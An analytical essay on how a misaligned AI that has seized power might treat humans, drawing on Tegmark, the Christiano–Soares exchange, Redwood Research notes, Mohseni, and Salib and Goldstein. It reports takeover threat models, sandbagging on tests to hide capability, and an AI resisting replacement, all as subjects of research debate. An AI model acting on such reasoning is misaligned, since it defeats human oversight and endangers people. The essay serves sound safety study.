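### How far a ban on rival AI would reach

An AI that was content to police people might choose hands-off rule, forbidding a short list of things and otherwise not interfering. The list would have to include building a rival AI. That takes chips, electricity and technical knowledge, and the more completely the ruling AI controlled one of these, the less it would need to control the others.

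Chips are probably the easiest thing to control. Advanced chips come from a few very large factories, and the biggest AI systems train in data centres that use as much electricity as a city. The ruling AI could take over these sites and still let people have phones, cars and hospital equipment.

It could not leave research alone for long, though, because better methods let people do the same work with fewer chips. Suppose it takes 100,000 chips to train a dangerous AI today and researchers halve that number every year. After ten years it would take about 100 chips, which someone could hide in a basement. Nobody knows how low the number could go, but a commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* points out that the mathematician John von Neumann's brain ran on about 20 watts, which is less than many laptops use.

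The AI could respond by lowering the limit on private computing year after year, until people had to give up their laptops and phones. Or it could forbid research that let people do more with each chip. That would mean banning most work on machine learning and chip design, and perhaps the parts of neuroscience that might let someone copy how the brain works. It might also forbid genetic changes that produced much more intelligent people, since such people could be better at building a rival.

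Medicine would suffer if researchers could no longer train their own systems to look for new drugs. The ruling AI could make up for this by doing the work itself or renting out computing power that it supervised. People might then have better medicine than they do now, but they would depend on the AI for it.

Schools would be harder to restrict without doing wider damage, because machine learning rests largely on calculus, linear algebra and probability, which engineers also need for bridges and power grids. If the AI had firm control of chips, it could leave this teaching alone, since even people who knew exactly how to train a superintelligence could not do it without powerful computers. If people kept such computers, the AI might have to end advanced courses in machine learning and delete papers and code from millions of machines.

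The same is true of private communication. The AI could let people plot freely if they cannot get chips. But people who can get chips may try to hide what they are doing, as Soares expects, and the AI would then have reason to read their messages. Even if it blocked almost nothing, many people would write differently if they knew it could read everything.

Governments could keep their courts, taxes and elections, but they could not keep an army capable of attacking the AI's data centres or refuse its inspectors entry to a factory. It is less clear whether the AI would have to ban a party that campaigned to replace it. It might let the party hold rallies and only check that it wasn't buying chips, while a more cautious AI might ban the party for bringing together people who could build a rival. An AI that served a few controllers would be more likely to impose bans that its security didn't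 require, because those controllers might have political enemies of their own.

The AI would also have a reason to restrict travel, because settlers far enough from Earth could build factories that its guards could not easily reach. It might therefore let people live anywhere on Earth but either forbid them to settle in space or send guards with those who do.

The AI could leave most other parts of life alone. Religion, art, family life, local government and most trade do not bring anyone closer to building a superintelligence, so controlling them would not make the AI more secure. There would be exceptions, such as a sect that believed it had a duty to build one, or parents who wanted genetically enhanced children.

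How much the AI would forbid depends on what it values. A ban on electricity would be much easier to check than a limit on computing power, because satellites can detect lights at night. Checking computing power takes careful inspection. An AI that wanted people to survive but did not care how they lived might therefore ban electricity. It might also keep only a few thousand people, since they would need fewer guards than 8 billion. Only an AI that placed some value on people's own projects would have a reason to do the extra work of enforcing a narrower ban.

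### An AI built to interfere as little as possible

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark imagined an AI with this kind of restraint built in, which he calls the Gatekeeper. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises it as one of twelve possible futures from the book. The Gatekeeper's goal is to prevent anyone from creating another superintelligence while interfering as little as necessary. People living under it have plenty of helper robots slightly less intelligent than humans, and some people have merged with machines to become cyborgs. But the Gatekeeper holds back technological progress forever.

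Two of Tegmark's other futures also prevent superintelligence, but they change daily life much more. In the one he calls "1984", a surveillance state run by humans bans certain kinds of AI research. In "Reversion", people go back to living without modern technology, in the style of the Amish. The Gatekeeper would prefer a ban on large data centres to either of these, if that ban worked, because part of its goal is to limit interference. An AI that wanted only to survive would have no such preference and might choose "Reversion" because it was easier to enforce.

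Even the Gatekeeper would need to know how much risk it could accept. If its builders told it to rule out another superintelligence completely, it might have to watch everyone all the time, since any gap in surveillance would leave some chance of one being built. If they allowed a small risk, it could leave people more privacy. A single helper robot slightly less intelligent than a human is no threat, but a million of them working together day and night might do the research that the Gatekeeper was meant to prevent, so it would have to limit what the robots worked on as well as how intelligent they were.

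## Would the AI care about humans a little, and would that be enough?

Tegmark's Gatekeeper restrains itself because its builders gave it that goal. Nobody would have designed a misaligned AI to hold back, so any restraint would have to come from preferences it picked up by accident. Even weak preferences might be enough, since keeping Earth livable would probably take less than a billionth of a patient AI's resources. Christiano and Soares argued at length online about slight caring, a preference about humans so weak that the AI would spend only a billionth or a trillionth of its resources on it. Christiano thinks an AI could easily end up with such a preference, but Soares thinks most forms of it would do us little good.

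### Why an AI might care a little

Christiano starts from how people treat creatures that have no power over them. He defines "kindness" as caring whether the weak agents that happen to exist get what they want, and measures it by the share of resources an agent would spend on helping them get it. People kill cows for meat, but they wouldn't kill them for an arbitrarily small gain, and many care a little about what the cows want. He thinks humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on weak creatures. A trillionth would be about $100 a year, and he thinks most societies would spend much more than that on protecting the environment, or even on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

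Humans are the only highly intelligent minds we have observed. Anyone confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth of its resources on people must therefore be confident that it would be at least a million times less kind than we are. Christiano sees no good argument for that much confidence.

He also expects an AI's preferences to be messy, with many separate parts, and each part is another chance for some kindness to get in. Suppose an AI has n preferences, and each has an independent probability q of being kind in his sense. The chance that at least one of them is kind is

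1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If an AI has a thousand preferences, and each independently has a one in a thousand chance of being kind to humans, the chance that at least one is kind is 63%. If the AI divided its resources equally among its preferences, that one would get a thousandth of them, far more than people need. But if each preference has only a one in a million chance of being kind, the chance that at least one is falls to 0.1%. It also falls if the preferences share a common origin, because a thousand preferences that all grew out of a drive to score well in training might all be kind or all be unkind.

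Christiano argues that training would not by itself remove such a small concern for humans, because an AI that gave up a trillionth of its resources would perform just as well as one that gave up nothing. He accepts that, by the same reasoning, training would not specifically instill that concern either, and says the outcome depends mostly on the quirks of how minds form.

One objection is that humans are impressed by their own quirks, and kindness may be one of them. We like ice cream, but we shouldn't expect an alien to like it. Christiano replies that any species that built a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would spare it, so we aren't asking about kindness just because we happen to be kind.

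Yudkowsky has listed about ten accidents of human history that may have made us kind, such as our need to trade favours, our use of empathy to predict each other, and our religions. As Christiano understands him, Yudkowsky gives aliens perhaps a 5% chance of being kind and AIs almost none. Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from the list. He thinks that if many different accidents can each produce some kindness, other minds will probably have accidents of their own that do the same. He accepts that arguments like Yudkowsky's could lower the chance of an AI being kind to 50% or somewhat less, but not to almost nothing.

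He finds one counterargument more persuasive. Evolution shaped our preferences while our ancestors were not very clever and has had little time to remove kindness since, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent. He agrees that an AI trained for long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious handicap would eventually stop being kind.

Competition between AIs could have the same effect before any of them secured power. If the AIs that grew fastest made the most copies of themselves, even a small handicap from caring about humans could matter after enough generations. Greenblatt replied that an AI could care about humans but still put gaining power first, then act on that care once it was safe. That would work unless protecting people during the competition slowed the AI down so much that it lost.

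### Caring in the right way

Soares concedes that people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying the preferences of existing weak agents "in precisely the right way". But he thinks few AIs that cared about us at all would care in that way, and that getting an AI to do so is a large part of the alignment problem.

He gives the example of an AI trying to satisfy a baby. The baby has never asked to grow up, so the AI has to decide whether to let it. An adult's preferences are clearer, but the AI must still choose between what the person says, what the person does, and what the person would want after learning more and thinking longer. People often disagree about which of these to respect.

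Soares also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might pay $5 to let all the fish in the world have what they want, but not if he could instead spend it on helping the fish become intelligent and learn what friendship means. He guesses that humans who met a young alien civilisation would try to teach it friendship too. An AI might likewise start with a slight wish to help people but find something similar that it would rather do.

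Christiano answered that most people who wanted to help a creature would ask it first, and would try another plan if it hated theirs. He thinks common ideas of autonomy and self-determination are enough to avoid doing something the creature considers as bad as murder, even without a complete theory of what it would want on reflection.

Soares worried mainly that people could agree to every step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start, like a teenager who gets the power to commit permanently to a foolish philosophy. This is a real danger when an AI keeps offering people new powers, but an AI that offered them nothing would not create it.

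By the end of the exchange, Soares gave slightly more weight to the possibility that a misaligned AI would keep existing humans alive and warp them in some direction it preferred. He was still unsure whether he would go above 90% confidence in his main view, that people would end up dead.

Another participant in the exchange doubted that kindness would survive as an AI grew wiser. People in earlier ages cared about gods and spirits, and their descendants stopped because they no longer believed that "god" described anything real, not because they had decided to be cruel. An AI might similarly conclude that "existing agents" or "preferences" were confused ideas, and redirect its kindness towards all possible minds, or towards some ideal human who did not resemble us.

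Greenblatt found it implausible that most humans would end up like that. He expected most people, after long reflection, would still want to preserve humans or aliens who did not want to die. Christiano agreed. Their reply is convincing about people, who would be deciding the fate of creatures like themselves, but less reassuring about an AI, which could take the same idea much further and has no similar stake in the answer.

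### Does learning from human text help?

Christiano and Soares mostly discussed minds in general. Developers today build their most capable AIs from large language models, which learn by predicting enormous amounts of human writing. They then train the models further, often by having people rate the answers and reinforcing the ones people like. Several contributors to the later debate argued that this training should make slight caring much more likely than in a mind picked at random, because the model has absorbed how people treat each other and has been rewarded for being considerate.

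But human writing also includes the views of people who gave animals or foreigners no moral weight, and a model learns to imitate them too. An AI with kindness like ours might also extend it only to its own group, as many humans have, and exclude us.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a different reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI that behaves kindly 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% kind, because its drives might lead to kind behaviour only in the situations it met in training. Once it could reshape the world, it would have vastly more options, and the same drives could lead it to something very different. They also think even real concern for people would probably not survive once the AI began reflecting on its goals and modifying itself.

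Some people doubt that an AI would start caring about things merely because its training text mentions them, since it would then care about Hell about as much as Heaven. Training on people's ratings should reduce this problem, because people tend to rate talk of helping others above talk of torturing them. It is unclear whether the ratings change what the model wants or only how it behaves, and measurements of current models' values cannot show how an AI would act once it had secured power.

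A takeover would itself be evidence about the AI's values. One reader of Redwood Research's notes argued that many things would have to go right in training for an AI to care about humans for their own sake, and that if they did, there would probably be no takeover. The argument is fair, but it goes too far if it rules out slight caring. An AI could care far too little about people to give up the world for them but enough to leave them one planet. The argument is also weaker if humans hand over control gradually, because the AI would not have to defy anyone to gain power.

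### A weak preference may not get a small share

Another reader of the Redwood Research notes argued that someone who slightly prefers humans to survive won't necessarily spend a small share of their resources on it. If he valued a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents, he said, he wouldn't spend 1% of his fruit budget on apples. He would buy only peaches, unless he also wanted variety.

An AI might weigh human survival against the galaxies it could reach. Delaying its expansion by a month to protect Earth would put at least ten billion stars out of its reach. If the AI makes that comparison, it will spare people only if it values them more than what else it could do with those stars. Even a preference that seems weak compared with the whole reachable universe would have to be very strong by ordinary standards.

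Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which the AI would give up a billionth of its resources, however much that was. The month's delay would use about a sixtieth of that billionth. He argued that humans often care in this way, and that even people who try to do the most good overall probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

The first reader suspected that this was a human weakness with large numbers that a more capable mind would outgrow. Greenblatt accepted that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would not spare us. But people usually refrain from murder because the victim exists and doesn't want to die, regardless of what else they could make from the victim's atoms. An AI with that kind of preference would not need to weigh sparing humanity against gaining more galaxies.

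Both kinds of caring are possible, and an AI with thousands of preferences might have some of each. The argument from messy preferences gives no reason to expect the kind that protects us more than the other. Another reader of the notes added that the AI could care about a vast number of other things as much as it cared about us. If it wanted to give each of them a billionth of its resources, it would run out after a billion of them.

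### Ways for free people to get what they want

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares then grant much of Christiano's case for the sake of argument. They imagine that an AI picks up a preference for "free people getting what they want", among millions or billions of others, and spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources on it. They list ways this could still turn out badly, only some of which involve the AI interfering with people.

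| What the AI does | Does it interfere? | How people come to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Grants every wish within a small budget, without safeguards | No | Someone wishes for humanity's destruction |
| Keeps people apart so they can't kill each other, then grants limited wishes | Yes | Most people ruin their own minds or lives |
| Builds a small world and satisfies all their apparent preferences | Partly, by choosing where they live | The AI also satisfies spite and the desire for revenge |
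| Governs by the values of the 2020s | Yes | People grow wiser, but the rules stay the same |
| Lets people change, but steers how | Yes, perhaps unnoticed | They become what the AI prefers |
| Counts nearly all life forms as people | Not necessarily | The AI builds a paradise for nematode worms |
| Scans people's brains, runs them in a simulation and then leaves them alone | Yes at first, then no | Whoever masters the simulation first rules for ever |

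Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples, not predictions. They expect that the AI would never form such a preference, and that if it did, the result would be stranger than anything on the list. They don't say how likely each example is, but an AI that had secured power would have reasons to avoid some and choose others.

A self-preserving AI would be unlikely to grant people's wishes without safeguards. Someone would soon wish for a rival AI, so the ruling AI would have to refuse at least some requests to protect itself. Once it was checking wishes for danger, it could easily refuse a request to destroy humanity too. To grant that request, it would have to ignore that dead people can't go on getting what they want. It would therefore destroy humanity on request only if it cared about each wish just at the moment of granting it.

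Keeping people apart is more plausible, because isolated people would find it harder to build a rival. But they would not be "free", as the preference requires, and separating billions of people who wanted to live together would take a lot of work. An AI with good control of chip factories would have little security reason to do it.

If an AI had learned a fixed picture of people's wants from text written in the 2020s, it might enforce the values of that decade. If it had instead learned to care about whatever people currently want, its goals for them would change as their wants did. An AI that protected its goals would preserve either kind of concern, so the outcome would depend on which kind training had produced. Training an AI to follow a written set of approved values would make the fixed kind more likely, though developers might also write that people should be able to change their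 minds.

The AI could steer people without forbidding anything. It might already be supplying their medicine and computing power, and it would probably talk to many of them. Almost anything it said would influence someone. To leave people's development alone, it would have to want to avoid influencing them and notice when it was doing so. It might also have a reason to encourage habits of mind that made people less interested in building a rival. Steering is therefore the most likely of the supplement's examples, and it would also be the hardest for people to detect.

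Whether the AI would scan people's brains instead of keeping them alive depends partly on how little it cares about them. Christiano accepted that if the AI devoted only a trillionth of its resources to humans, the difference between living people and stored copies of their brains would become important. At a billionth, he didn't think anyone had to die. Greenblatt argued in the Redwood Research discussion that it would be natural for an AI that cared about people's wishes not to scan anyone who regarded this as death, since keeping people physically alive would take only slightly more resources.

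The concern about nematodes depends on whom the AI counts as a person. Human text uses "people" almost entirely for humans, so an AI that learned the idea of a person from us seems less likely to make the mistake of including nematodes than to make most others. An AI that reached its own conclusions about which minds matter might still include many other animals, or favour new minds that it considered better than ours.

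The best reply to much of the list is that an AI that doubted it could help people could choose not to. Another participant in Christiano and Soares's exchange said that if he feared ruining an alien's life by giving it power or wisdom, he wouldn't give it any. Someone else proposed strict non-intervention as a first approximation to kindness. An AI would need a much less detailed understanding of human happiness to leave people alone than to make them happy. Leaving them alone would also prevent the disasters with wishes, and nobody would get superhuman help in taking revenge on their neighbours.

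An AI that left people alone would not protect them from each other. In the simulation, people come to harm because the AI leaves them alone with a world that one person can conquer. On Earth, people could still fight wars or set up brutal governments, as they do now. Preventing this would require the AI to interfere, so an AI that wanted only to leave people alone would have to let it happen.

The preference for "free people getting what they want" also combines two aims that can conflict. An AI that put more weight on "getting what they want" would keep intervening to help, while one that put more weight on "free" might leave people with poverty and disease that it could easily end. Only an AI that gave weight to both, and asked people which they preferred, would come close to what Christiano has in mind.

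### Would it edit the people it kept?

Yudkowsky and Soares's strongest argument is that the AI's other preferences would affect how it acted on any care for humans. People who want to preserve nature would still, if they could, remove the mosquitoes that kill children. They might also anaesthetize an animal that insect larvae were eating alive, or get rid of the larvae altogether. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement suggests that an AI that liked having humans around would also want to make changes, and might preserve a version of humanity that it had edited to be more agreeable.

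Earth's small share of the available resources would not protect people from being altered. An AI might refrain from killing people because doing so would gain it only a billionth more resources, but altering them would take very few resources. Suppose it valued people as they are at a billionth of everything it had, and slightly altered people at 1.1 billionths. It would then alter them if doing so took less than a tenth of a billionth of its resources, unless it gave their objections enough weight to outweigh the gain.

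People don't treat everything they love this way. Another contributor to the later debate pointed out that someone who loves their country's culture would still change much of it if they could, but most people would not take their friends apart and reassemble them to suit their taste. We care about our friends partly as people whose consent matters. Christiano's argument depends on the AI caring about us in that way, not as it might care about a beautiful landscape.

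The same contributor thought this unlikely, because the way people care about friends developed over thousands of years in which those friends could complain, resist or leave. Developers can correct an AI during training, though much less precisely, but nobody could make it listen after it had secured power. This is a good reason to doubt that its caring would improve from then on. It is a weaker argument about how much the AI would care to begin with, since models learn from text that already contains the results of those complaints.

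Greenblatt also doubts that a misaligned AI would have strong preferences about the condition of the humans now alive. It could acquire such preferences because humans feature heavily in its training, but he expects that on reflection it would probably care about something more general. If he is right, the AI would have less reason to alter people and also less reason to preserve them.

In principle, developers could try to avoid these problems by making the AI care about what people are trying to do, or would want if they were wiser, without listing every human value. In a footnote to the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say this would be easier than solving all of moral philosophy and that humanity might manage it one day. They think it is far beyond present methods, under which developers train AIs they don't understand. An AI that merely left people alone would need something simpler,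 a reluctance to do things to people that they would refuse if they understood them. That reluctance would still have to cover influence that people didn't notice and so had no chance to refuse.

### Putting numbers on survival

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. Greenblatt calls his notes for Redwood Research speculative and low-effort, but he sets out each step, so readers can see where others disagree. All his figures assume that a misaligned AI has taken over.

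He begins with deaths from industrial expansion:

1. He gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive.
2. He gives about a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough. The AI might be too impatient or too busy racing other AIs. It might also just never get round to it, as people and companies rarely do a good job of very minor priorities. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives 68%, which he rounds to 70%.
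3. He gives perhaps a 30% chance that the AI has a large motive, worth more than a thousandth of its resources. This would usually overcome the obstacles, so he lowers the 20% to 15%, and the chance that people are protected rises to about 72%.
4. He raises it slightly again because the AI may not want a fast expansion at all.

This leaves about a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. He puts the expected share of people killed at about 30%. Half of that comes from extinction, and the rest about equally from cases where many people die and cases where fewer do.

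He then adds the chance that the AI actively wants to kill people or do something equivalent to them, which he puts at 8% for many deaths and 4% for extinction. Finally, if expansion has not wiped everyone out, he expects the takeover itself to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance that it kills everyone.

The three routes to extinction add up to about 23 or 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds roughly another 25% and brings the total expected deaths to about 50% of people. If an AI had already secured power with most people still alive, the danger from the takeover would have passed, and leaving it out lowers his estimate of the chance of extinction to a little under 20%.

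The 85% in Greenblatt's first step covers both the possibility that the AI would care about us and the possibility that outside parties might pay it to keep humans alive. In a later reply in the Redwood Research discussion, he estimated the two separately. He gave about a 35% chance that the AI itself would care enough to spend more than one ten-billionth of its resources on keeping people alive. He gave a 75% chance that outside payment would provide enough incentive, provided that the AI cared about such deals and nobody paid more for a different outcome.

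If those two chances were independent, at least one motive would be present about 84% of the time, close to his original 85%. But he agreed that they were linked, so the figure on his assumptions should be lower. If nobody compensated the AI, only the 35% chance of kindness would remain, and a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough would reduce that to 28%. Greenblatt's relative optimism about survival therefore depends more on compensation than on kindness. By then he had also raised his estimate that expansion would kill more than half of people, or do something equally bad to them, from about 25% to 35%, while leaving extinction at about 25%.

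Others thought the AI was much less likely to care. The reader who thought a takeover would show that alignment had failed put the total at no more than 10–15%, including payment by outsiders. He gave only about 1% to preferences the AI got from training. With Greenblatt's 20% discount, that total would leave people about a one-in-ten chance of protection from industrial expansion. Another reader thought the chance that niceness would save people should be at most about 25%, and said his own estimate was much lower.

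Christiano's estimate is close to Greenblatt's, with about a 50% chance that an AI takeover kills billions of people. Levin expects about 89% of people to die if there is a takeover. He also gives a 63% chance of very few deaths, which is consistent with the 89% if almost all of those cases involve no takeover. The other 37% would then be takeovers, including his 8% of in-between cases. If half of people die on average in the in-between cases and everyone dies in the remaining 29%, the expected share killed in a takeover is 33 out of 37, or 89%. His estimates therefore imply that a takeover in which hardly anyone dies is very unlikely, while Greenblatt and Christiano consider it quite likely.

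All these figures are estimates of survival, not freedom. Greenblatt counts people as dead if they are scanned against their wishes or if the AI changes them without their consent into extremely different people, for example by rewiring their brains to approve of it. But someone would count as a survivor even if they lived in a shelter on a ruined planet, lived under the fixed values of the 2020s, or were gently steered by the AI all their life. People can be free only if they survive, so his estimates imply at most about a 75% chance that a takeover leaves anyone free, but they set no lower limit.

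## Would the AI trade with humans or keep its promises to them?

An AI that cared nothing for people might still leave them alone if it gained by doing so. People might do work that it wanted, or be able to cause it losses in a fight. It might have promised to spare them, or expect someone else to reward it for its restraint. An indifferent AI like the pi calculator could have no other reason to leave people alone.

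### What people could still sell

A weak party can sometimes trade with one that is better at everything. Suppose an AI server can solve 100 research problems in an hour or inspect 10 machines, while a person can solve one problem or inspect one machine. The server is better at both jobs, but it gives up 10 solved problems for each machine it inspects, while the person gives up only one. Both gain if the person inspects the machines and the server gives the person something worth between one and 10 solved problems for each machine. Economists say the person has a comparative advantage in inspecting machines.

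The example assumes that the person is alive and has food, land and energy. Suppose the land and energy that support one worker for an hour could instead run the server for 12 minutes. The server would inspect two machines in those 12 minutes, while the worker would inspect one in the hour. If the AI can't take those resources, it does best by hiring the worker, but if it can, it does better by taking them and letting the worker starve. The economics writer Noah Smith thinks most people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI surpassed them at everything, because the supply of AI is limited. But Smith accepts that an AI able to take people's resources would be an exception, as Mohseni (2026) points out in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*.

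Even people whose property was safe might not earn enough to live on. If an AI can inspect a machine using a tenth of a cent of server time, nobody will pay a person more than that to do it. Similarly, horses and mules in the United States could still pull ploughs after tractors and motor vehicles arrived, but their numbers collapsed because their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

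Mohseni's model shows how much an AI would give people in return for their help. Suppose the AI cares only about its own output, and could produce a fraction θ of its full output without people. If it gives people a share x of all resources and they keep working, it produces 1 − x. It gains from the deal only if

x < 1 − θ.

An AI that could produce 99% as much alone as with people would give them less than 1% of resources. Making the AI a thousand times more capable wouldn't change this, because its output with and without people would grow by the same factor.

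A share that small might still be enough if AI made resources far more productive. In the version of the model that Mohseni uses for calculations, people who get s times as much from each unit of resources as they did before AI need a share of 1/s to be as well off as they were. That share is 1% if s is 100 and 0.1% if s is 1,000. With s at 1,000, people could still do well by trading with an AI that was 99% independent of them. Once θ reaches 1, no increase in productivity helps, because anything the AI gives people is a loss to it.

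People might also get less than the AI would be willing to give. An AI that bargains hard would give them only enough to keep them working. And if any of several groups could do the work, the groups would undercut each other until each got no more than it would have had without a deal.

### Bees, wolves and horses

A more hopeful argument draws on relationships between species. People could probably wipe out bees, but need them to pollinate crops. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, perhaps because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves find rodents more easily near the monkeys. Biologists call these mutually beneficial relationships mutualism. Species with nothing to offer each other often avoid each other, as people avoid jellyfish, or pay no attention, as people do with plankton. One species rarely exterminates another. A more capable AI would find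 it easier to kill us, but also easier to avoid us or work with us, so on this view its abilities alone give us no reason to expect extermination.

Supporters of this argument add that the main reason people don't hire ants is that they can't talk to them, whereas an AI could talk to us. If it wanted rare orchids, for example, it might find them by satellite and pay people to pick them.

But the number of species that people leave alone is weak evidence about how an AI would treat us if it wanted the land and other resources we live on. Most plankton have nothing that people badly want, while people have unintentionally destroyed many rainforest species by clearing land. An AI building factories across the planet would be more like the people clearing the forest. It would also pay people to pick orchids only until its robots could do it for less.

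Mohseni finds that very unequal partnerships in nature last either because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or because it controls how the weaker one breeds, as people do with farm animals. Our cells, for example, need mitochondria, which supply much of their energy. A single-celled organism called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it gained another way to do an essential job. Supporters of the mutualism argument accept that an AI might "farm" us, and point out that domestic cats no longer need to spend their days looking for food. Even if a cat's life is pleasant, though, its owner decides where it lives and whether it has kittens.

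The AI might also keep people in case it needed them later. Chakrabarti (2025) makes this argument in an open letter to future AIs, which updates a 2023 letter by James Miller and colleagues. An AI that is about to learn far more may discover a use for people, and bringing them back from extinction would probably take more effort than preserving them. But keeping only a few thousand people would preserve most of this benefit.

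### Settling instead of fighting

Matthew Barnett, of the AI start-up Mechanize, argues that a misaligned AI would probably rather reach a settlement with humans than fight them, because fighting usually leaves both sides worse off. He says wars between rational parties happen mainly when they misjudge each other's strength, can't trust each other to keep a deal, or want the same thing and can't divide it. He sees no good reason to expect any of these problems between humans and AI. Still, if AI powerful enough to transform the economy arrives this century, he puts the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at about 5%.

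Suppose an AI had a 60% chance of winning a conflict with humans, and the conflict would destroy 20% of what the two sides were fighting over. The winner would get the remaining 80%. On average, the AI would get 60% of that, or 48% of the original total, and humans would get 32%. Both sides would therefore do better on average by agreeing to a deal that gave humans between 32% and 52%, and the AI the rest, than by fighting.

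If the AI would win with probability p and conflict would destroy a share L of what is at stake, humans should accept any share above (1 − p)(1 − L), and the AI should offer anything up to 1 − p(1 − L). The difference between those two amounts is always L, so avoiding the damage makes a settlement possible whichever side is more likely to win.

| AI's chance of winning | Share that conflict destroys | Least humans should accept | Most the AI should offer |
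|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 32% | 52% |
| 100% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.02% |

An AI that is certain to win a fight with humans should still offer them up to 20% of what is at stake if fighting would destroy that much. If it is almost certain to win and would lose almost nothing by fighting, the most it should offer shrinks to nearly nothing. An AI that has secured power will usually be in that position.

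A very small incentive could be enough for an AI to leave Earth to humans. A patient AI would lose only about one part in 60 billion of what it could ever have by delaying its expansion to keep the planet livable. If killing everyone would destroy one ten-billionth of that total, it would do better to leave them Earth. But an impatient AI would care more about what it could use now, and people take up a large share of that. If all 8 billion people lived as densely as people do in Bangladesh, they would fill about 4% of Earth's land, and farms already cover about a third of it.

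A settlement could also be better for humans than fighting and still leave them worse off than they are now. Mohseni stresses that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get without a deal, and a powerful AI could make that outcome much worse for humans than their situation before AI. In the first example, humans who once had all the resources might settle for 40% of them. If AI had tripled what people could produce from the same resources, they would be better off than before. If they settled for 0.02%, they would need to produce 5,000 times as much from each unit of resources to be as well off as before.

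Mohseni accepts an exception for an AI that can get what it wants without taking anything people have. People would then lose nothing if bargaining failed. The exception fits an AI whose goal can be fully satisfied, but not one that wants every resource.

Barnett may also be too quick to dismiss misjudged strength as a cause of conflict. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists uncertainty about others' abilities and aims as a cause of damaging conflict that both sides could have avoided. Mohseni shows why an AI might deliberately keep people uncertain. If people would stop an AI they knew was highly capable, such an AI has a reason to do badly on their tests, even if it means them no harm. People would then not know how good a deal to expect. This problem fades after the AI has secured power, because it no longer has to hide what it can do, but the problem of trust remains.

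### Giving AIs a reason to keep the peace

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose making peace more valuable by giving AIs legal rights. They argue that present law pushes humans and advanced AIs towards conflict. For example, an AI company will want to replace a system that shares 40% of its goals with one that shares 80%. The first system therefore has a reason to resist, and people have a reason to stop it before it can.

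Game theorists call this kind of situation a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each side scores 3 if neither attacks and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would prefer peace to a fight.

Salib and Goldstein think that threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help much, because it already expects people to shut it down. Just promising not to shut it down wouldn't help much either, since people could later change their minds. A single grand peace treaty would also fail, in their view, because a side that had been destroyed couldn't sue the other for breaking it.

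They propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies can. An AI might then sell someone a cure for cancer in return for computing power. Each contract would be small enough for a court to enforce, and billions of them would make both sides much richer. In the invented example, if years of trade add 5 to each side's score when both keep the peace, peace is then worth 8 to each, twice what either could get by attacking a peaceful partner. Each would still attack if it expected the other to attack, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it.

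Rights would also give AIs something to lose, so courts could fine them for fraud or violence. Salib and Goldstein don't think AIs would need the vote or other political rights for this to work. They argue that people could keep selling their labor for longer than many expect, since AI time may become too valuable to spend on simple jobs.

This could plausibly make a takeover less attractive to an AI that still needs people, but it does much less once the AI has secured power. If people have nothing left to sell, the extra 5 disappears, and an AI that can attack without risk is better off doing so. Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AIs because such systems might need nothing from humans and have nothing to fear from them.

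The economist Robin Hanson hopes that even after people stop being useful, they could live on income from what they own, as retired people do, under laws that humans and AIs all accept. Several AIs that traded with each other might want to keep such laws, because taking one owner's property could make every other owner nervous. But they could also agree that only AIs have property rights, much as European settlers often respected each other's land titles while taking land from the people who already lived there. Mohseni adds that if people can't enforce the law themselves, whether it protects them depends on whoever does.

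### What an old promise is worth

The AI might have promised, before it secured power, to leave people alone. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes a long line of research on how cooperation fails when people can't make believable promises. A buyer and a seller can usually rely on courts or credit card companies to enforce a deal, but no court could enforce the AI's promise once it had secured power.

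Suppose an AI that still needs people offers them 40% of everything forever if they let it grow stronger. Once it reaches the position in the last row of the table, it could fight them and lose almost nothing, while keeping its promise would mean giving up about 40% of what it could have. People who foresee this should refuse to let it grow, even if both sides would have been richer had they trusted each other. In Mohseni's model, people also do best to stop the AI's progress if they expect a worse deal later, and a promise that bound the AI could leave both sides better off.

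After victory, the AI will keep its promise only if it loses more by breaking it than it gains. There are two main ways this could happen. It might value keeping its word, or it might need others to trust it. If v is what it would lose by its own standards, r is what it would lose through a damaged reputation, and g is what it would gain by breaking the promise, it keeps its word if

v + r > g.

The AI is therefore more likely to keep a small promise than a large one. To honour a promise of 40% of everything, it would have to value its word and reputation at least as much as 40% of everything. If it had promised only to leave people Earth, a patient AI would gain about one part in 60 billion by breaking the promise, so even a faint dislike of lying could be enough to stop it. People might be wise to ask for less. As with slight caring, though, the AI would have to respect what people meant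 by the promise, not just its wording.

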